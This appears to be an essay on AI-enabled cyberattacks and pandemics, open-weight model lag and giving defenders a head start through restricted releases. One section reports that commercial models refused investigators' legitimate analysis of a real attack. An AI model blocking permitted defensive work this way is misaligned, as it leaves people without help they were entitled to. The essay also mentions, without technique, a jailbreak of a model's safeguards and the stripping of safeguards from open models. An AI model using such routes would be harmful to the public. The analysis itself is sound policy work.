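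An ability becomes more dangerous once it spreads beyond the companies that developed it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The strongest open model, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on simulated networks. AISI tested only two recent open models, so the evidence that the gap has narrowed is tentative.

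None of these doubling times can substitute for *D*. Being able to complete tasks twice as long might enable several new kinds of misuse, or none. The measurements suggest that *D* is getting shorter, but *R* may be changing too.

### Which steps of defence can speed up

Defenders can use the same tools, as Mozilla did with Firefox. If AI speeds up every step of defence as much as it speeds up attack, the ratio *R*/*D* stays the same.

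But some steps hardly speed up at all, and they limit how quickly correction can happen. Suppose correction takes 24 months, and AI can do half of that work ten times faster but can't speed up the other half. The total falls to 13.2 months. If new capabilities meanwhile arrive every four months instead of every twelve, the number still uncorrected at any time rises from 2 to 3.3. Even if AI did its half instantly, the number would be 3.

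| | AI may shorten | AI can do much less to shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding flaws, checking reports, writing and testing patches | Replacing unsupported devices, finding a safe time to restart a hospital's systems |
| Medicine | Designing a vaccine, analysing trial results | Waiting for immunity to develop, observing infections in a trial, producing and delivering doses |
| Rules | Drafting texts, comparing options | Reaching agreement, ratifying treaties, building trust in the authorities |

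Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days, so a tool that designed vaccines instantly would have saved hardly any time. Software testing can also depend on real use, because some faults, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, appear only under heavier loads.

Some delays are useful because they give people time to object to a bad treaty or an unsafe drug, and a government that removed them would correct its mistakes less reliably. Automatic defences against software attacks carry a similar risk. Only they could have limited a worm as fast as Slammer, but a false alarm could lead them to shut down a hospital network just as quickly.

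Defenders can often take the slow steps before an attack instead of trying to speed them up. South Korea did this after MERS, when it changed its rules on approving tests. A firewall that blocks unnecessary traffic would have protected a database server from Slammer even if its owner had never heard of the flaw. Such preparation is the strongest answer to fast attacks, but it has the weakness Wentworth describes, which is that people have to know roughly what to prepare for. Hardening a system requires less foresight than patching it.

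### Whether attackers will use the time they gain

Physical work slows attackers as well as defenders. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices and the history of Stuxnet are good evidence that not every advance in AI will immediately cause a biological or industrial disaster.

Most of the physical work in a biological attack, however, comes before the pathogen is released. This work may delay the release by years, but a contagious pathogen then spreads without further effort by the attacker, while defenders still have to make and deliver every dose. The delay therefore gives defenders more time to prepare for an engineered pathogen, but no more time to respond to one. A self-spreading software attack requires little physical work at any stage.

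Another reply is that very few people want to cause mass harm. This is a strong protection while few people have the ability, but it weakens as more people gain it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, though he has no measurement to support this. At one in a million, about 8,000 people worldwide would be willing, but they are dangerous only if they are also capable. If 30,000 people are capable of an attack, as Esvelt estimated for certain pathogens, the expected number who are both capable and willing is 0.03. If ten million people are capable, it is ten. The calculation assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated, but capable people may be more or less willing than others.

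The argument from motives is weaker for software, because an attacker can cause great harm without wanting to. The Morris worm and Slammer did their damage by overloading computers or networks, not by destroying anything. Extortionists have disabled cities' services for money. But most criminals need a working internet and victims who can pay, so they have a reason to avoid a general collapse.

Observed exploitation has not surged either. VulnCheck's count of newly published flaws that attackers used within a month stayed level in the first half of 2026, while AI's measured ability rose steeply. This is some evidence against the view that every improvement in attack tools quickly leads to more attacks. It also suggests that attackers are not yet exhausting defenders through the number of attacks, though the count covers flaws rather than victims.

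VulnCheck's period is too early to settle the matter. AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If open-weight models remained four to seven months behind, equally capable ones would appear between August and November 2026, after VulnCheck's period had ended. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the April jump in capability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, still trailed the leading American closed models.

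A steady count of attacks is even less informative about a sudden jump in capability or attacks prepared in secret, because in both cases the record would look normal until the large attack. But the record can't support a prediction of such an attack either, since the prediction fits any record so far. People who expect one need other evidence, such as tests that show a sharp jump in what a model can do, or investigations that find attackers already hidden in many networks.

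## Giving defenders a head start

A fast attack does little harm if defenders have already fixed the weaknesses it would use. Several researchers therefore want defenders to have a head start, a period in which they have each dangerous capability before likely attackers do. Developers can create one by limiting who may use a new AI model. Governments can lengthen it by slowing the model's spread, or by starting work on defences before anyone has built the model.

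### How much work a head start requires

Let *H* be the length of the head start. A machine *i* is safe from the new capability only if its response time fits within that period:

*R*ᵢ ≤ *H*

The clock starts on the day defenders get the tool, so the search for the flaw counts too.

The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws gives an idea of the work involved. Suppose each side at first finds 20% of the flaws, and a new tool raises this to 80% for whoever has it.

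| Stage | Defenders find | Attackers find | Patch coverage | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | 20% | 20% | 80% | 17 |
| Only defenders have it | 80% | 20% | 80% | 7 |
| Attackers catch up, and nothing else has changed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 29 |
| Attackers catch up, but defenders have used the time well | 95% | 80% | 95% | 8 |

In the third row, attackers have more usable flaws than before the tool existed, even though defenders had it first. To bring the number back down to 17, defenders would have to use their head start to find about 89% of the flaws and raise coverage to about 89% as well.

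### Developing the defence first

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development, which he later recommended for a vulnerable world. He argued that people may be unable to prevent a feasible technology forever, but they can influence which technologies arrive first. The essay *Differential technological development* quotes his example of nanotechnology, where he wanted defence systems to come before the means of attack.

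Giving defenders a head start is easiest when the protective technology is separate from the dangerous one. A government can pay for air filters without helping anyone to make a pathogen. But attackers and defenders want the same software for finding flaws, so a government can only influence who gets it first.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants people to speed up technologies that are better at protecting than destroying. He is also concerned with who holds power, so he wants people to choose technologies that work without a trusted authority in charge. He calls this philosophy d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He set it out in "My techno-optimism", an essay that, according to Fortune (2023), answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

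Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the new virus, pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect it, and within weeks hospitals can make a vaccine from public instructions. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60% of them also wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak in two months. The story is aspirational, but its order of events is sensible because the filters are in place before the virus appears.

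He distrusts central control because the centre is often the source of the danger, and he cites the WHO's slowness to accept that COVID-19 was airborne. But he found one criticism of his first essay compelling, which is that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up defence may not be enough, and governments may also have to slow the dangerous work.

Buterin would start with legal liability, and one of his proposals would make the owners of hijacked equipment liable if an AI system uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give companies a reason to protect strangers as well as themselves, though the burden would be greatest for organisations that can least afford good security. If liability were too weak, he would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. To make that possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless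 three international bodies signed an approval each week.

Such a pause would lengthen many head starts at once, but it fits awkwardly with his dislike of central control. He tries to limit the three bodies' power by making approval all-or-nothing, so that they could not switch off one user and spare another.

### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a head start in AI tends to end. They express a model's performance *p* as a function of *i*, the money its developer spends on computing for training:

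*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Improvements in hardware and algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead.

The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for this kind of task every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost about every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual fall of over 200-fold.

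Yet cheaper computing explains only part of how quickly capabilities spread. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In that time, the cost of training would fall by roughly a third to a half, which is far too little for a criminal gang to train its own leading model. The gang can catch up anyway because another well-funded company trains a similar model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Publication ends the head start at once, and the company cannot reverse it. Stealing the weights would have much the same effect for the thief.

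Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the critical period. They want developers to tell governments about such capabilities early, and to use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. Defending with a stronger model works less well near a performance ceiling, where extra ability brings little benefit. Once the best model can find every important flaw in a program, a rival that catches up can find them too. Even then, the richer company may be able to run more copies of its model.

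### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner builds a strategy around this period in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), which rejects the idea of keeping dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. A government can keep track of the most advanced models because only a few companies can afford to train them. But the level of capability needed to help a novice attack a power grid is fixed, and more people can afford to train a model that reaches it every year.

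She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch only a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's alternative is an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability. Defenders can use it to train the staff of power and water companies, put new defensive tools into common software, and plan for recovery. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers delay open release for a limited time and that researchers forecast a capability before it arrives, so that defenders can start sooner. She admits the buffer may still be too short, particularly if someone finds a technique that suddenly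 makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide a way to decide what to do with the time. They separate controls on AI itself from adaptation, which reduces the harm once people have the technology. Adaptation can happen at three points, which their example of an attack on critical infrastructure illustrates:

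- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or less attractive, for instance through international agreements on prosecuting attackers.
- **Defence** stops an attempted attack from succeeding, for instance by repairing flaws.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from a successful attack, for instance with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

Societies have to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure the result, then repeat the process. Bernardi and colleagues warn that this can take a very long time. Effective measures against smoking, for example, came decades after people understood the danger. They recommend releasing advanced models in stages to gain time. Their framework helps identify options, but they make no claim about how well each one works. It is still a useful correction to a policy that uses the whole head start for patching, because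 other measures, such as backup generators in hospitals, help whichever flaw the attacker used.

### Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

AI companies began applying a version of this policy on 7 April 2026, with Project Glasswing. On 22 May Anthropic said it was still withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon.

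In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards on cyber tasks. It published the safety report for Fable 5 and its companion Mythos 5 on 9 June, 18 days after saying that nobody had adequate safeguards. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the US government then used export controls to block distribution of both models because of reports of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Hugging Face was using Fable in July, so the block had either ended by then or did not apply to everyone.

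On 1 September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capability.

For Mythos Preview, the length of the head start depends on the attacker. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which is the lower end of AISI's range for cyber tasks. If the same lags apply to Mythos Preview, they give the following dates.

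| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report for a public model with safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| Open-weight equivalent, if the lag is four months | 7 August | 122 |
| Open-weight equivalent, if the lag is seven months | 7 November | 214 |

The last two dates are projections, and open models may take longer to match April's jump in ability. Estimates of the lag also depend on the test. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI found it closer to older models, and because AISI tested cyber skill, its longer estimate of the lag is the better guide for this section. If the same lags hold for Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early January and early April 2027.

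Someone misusing Fable 5 must first get past its safeguards, and Anthropic can close the account or block the jailbreak, whereas someone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and work unobserved. Defenders' head start may therefore have ended in June against attackers who could get past the safeguards, but lasted until at least August against those who needed an unrestricted model.

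### Whether repairs fit into the time

On the most favourable figures, defenders finish patching in time. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw and Verizon's median of 43 days to install a patch add up to 57 days, just within the 63 days before the June safety report.

In a slower case, if a maintainer uses all 90 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy allows and the user takes another 43, the repair takes 133 days, which misses the August date but meets the November one. But those 133 days start when someone finds the flaw, and partners did not find every flaw on the first day. The fix for a flaw they found 100 days into the project would reach that user on day 233, after even the seven-month head start had ended.

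The open-source results were worse than either calculation. On 2 November, when the longest estimated head start was almost over, only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported had a known patch. Large companies probably did better at patching their own products, so the head start was much more valuable for some software than for other software.

Disclosing a flaw can also cut short defenders' head start on it. In an isolated laboratory, a researcher at the security company Radware gave an AI agent a short public notice that described a flaw but included no exploit. He had a working exploit within a couple of hours. He calls this one experiment, not a benchmark, and Radware sells protection against such attacks. Still, if attackers can do this regularly, defenders gain little from finding a flaw months early unless users install the patch almost immediately.

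### Defenders outside the programme

A restricted release favours the organisations the developer chooses, which rarely include small ones. Small organisations still benefit when one of those chosen fixes software they use, but not when the flaw is in their own code.

Radware notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited weaknesses in its own code and configuration. Such flaws may never enter a public catalogue, and no outside supplier can patch them. A company has to find them itself, so it needs access to a capable tool.

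Anthropic has tried to widen access by offering the partners' tools to qualifying customers' security teams. But a firm that waited for Fable 5 in June had at most about two to five months before an equivalent open-weight model was projected to arrive, compared with four to seven for the partners. It also needed staff who could act on the results, and many of the late-patching firms that Murphy and Stone describe lack such staff.

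### When safeguards block the defender

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best-documented case of safeguards hindering the people they are meant to protect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its investigators asked leading commercial models to analyse real attack commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they had refused "a large part of that work".

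The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. It does not confirm the refusals, so the evidence for them is Hugging Face's own account. That account is plausible, since analysing an attack and preparing one can involve the same material.

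People drew much broader conclusions from this. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, told his followers that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The developer Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

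Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, which the evidence supports better. It advised that before an attack happens, defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves, and it wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A self-run model also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the organisation, which would be a good reason to use one even if the commercial models had refused nothing.

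Developers can reduce the problem by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals work without some of the safeguards, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access after the attack. But approval is not much use unless it comes before an emergency, because a hospital that first hears of the programme while intruders are in its network will probably look for another tool.

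### Secrecy and concentrated power

Defenders who find flaws early have to keep them secret until users can install a patch, so their results are hard to check. In a post on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier criticises Glasswing for missing details and also says it is simply untrue that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, attackers already had equivalent tools in April, and restricting access to Mythos gave defenders very little advantage.

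One of Schneier's readers replied that he could not know this either without the unpublished data. The disagreement may be partly about two different skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. AISI's tests support the claim about attacks, at least on simulated networks. So the head start was probably shorter for finding ordinary flaws than for turning them into working attacks. Independent testers with early access can settle such questions without publishing a list of unpatched flaws, though outsiders have to trust the testers.

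The objection about concentration of power is harder to answer. During a head start, a company decides who counts as a defender, and in June the US government decided whether the company could distribute its models at all. The leading companies may keep control over the latest capability even though, as a supporter of Toner's approach can reply, each restriction lasts only months. The performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe means that these companies will usually have a newer capability by the time an old one spreads.

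A careful company cannot guarantee defenders a head start, because a competitor can release a similar model without restrictions. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures were voluntary. The length of the head start therefore depends largely on the least cautious developer able to build such a model.

### The case for open release

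Delangue argues that attackers already use AI agents without safeguards, and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same ability. Hugging Face's investigation supports him on one point. Without GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only about a month earlier, the investigators would have had to use a weaker model or wait for permission.

Open models also let outside researchers check a developer's claims, and they reduce dependence on a few companies. But giving everyone access at the same time removes the defenders' head start. In the illustration above, both sides move directly from the first row to the third, and the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 17 to 29. Open release would be the better policy if it raised coverage or defensive search enough to offset this, for example because thousands of small firms began to repair their own code. Nobody has yet measured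 whether small firms do this.

Delaying a tool's open release by some months preserves some of the benefits of both restricting and releasing it. Defenders get time to repair the most widely used software, and everyone later gets a tool that no company can withdraw. The delay does little to protect users if patches do not reach them before the release.

### Biology needs a longer head start

A few months can be enough to repair a web browser, but not to build vaccine factories, stockpile protective equipment or fit air-cleaning systems in ordinary buildings. Repairing DNA screening software after Microsoft's tests took ten months, even though the work involved only computer programs and the companies wanted to cooperate.

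The assumption that careful leading companies will discover a dangerous capability first is also weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousand times less computation to train than GPT-3, a language model of the same year. A small team might therefore be the first to build a dangerous specialised tool, and might publish it before anyone understood the risk. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

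The physical work of an attack is a partial compensation, because it may delay the attack until long after the model has spread.

Governments can use some of the head start to control physical inputs. Pilz and colleagues recommend checks on DNA orders and laboratory equipment, which would still work after the knowledge had spread. Developers can also restrict a model's knowledge of virology for longer than its knowledge of software flaws, though Bernardi and colleagues warn that this hinders students and scientists who work on disease.

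Work on defences that take years to build has to start from a forecast. In 2025, Toner thought that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. That year, the United States suspended its DNA screening rule and began to wind down mRNA vaccine projects.
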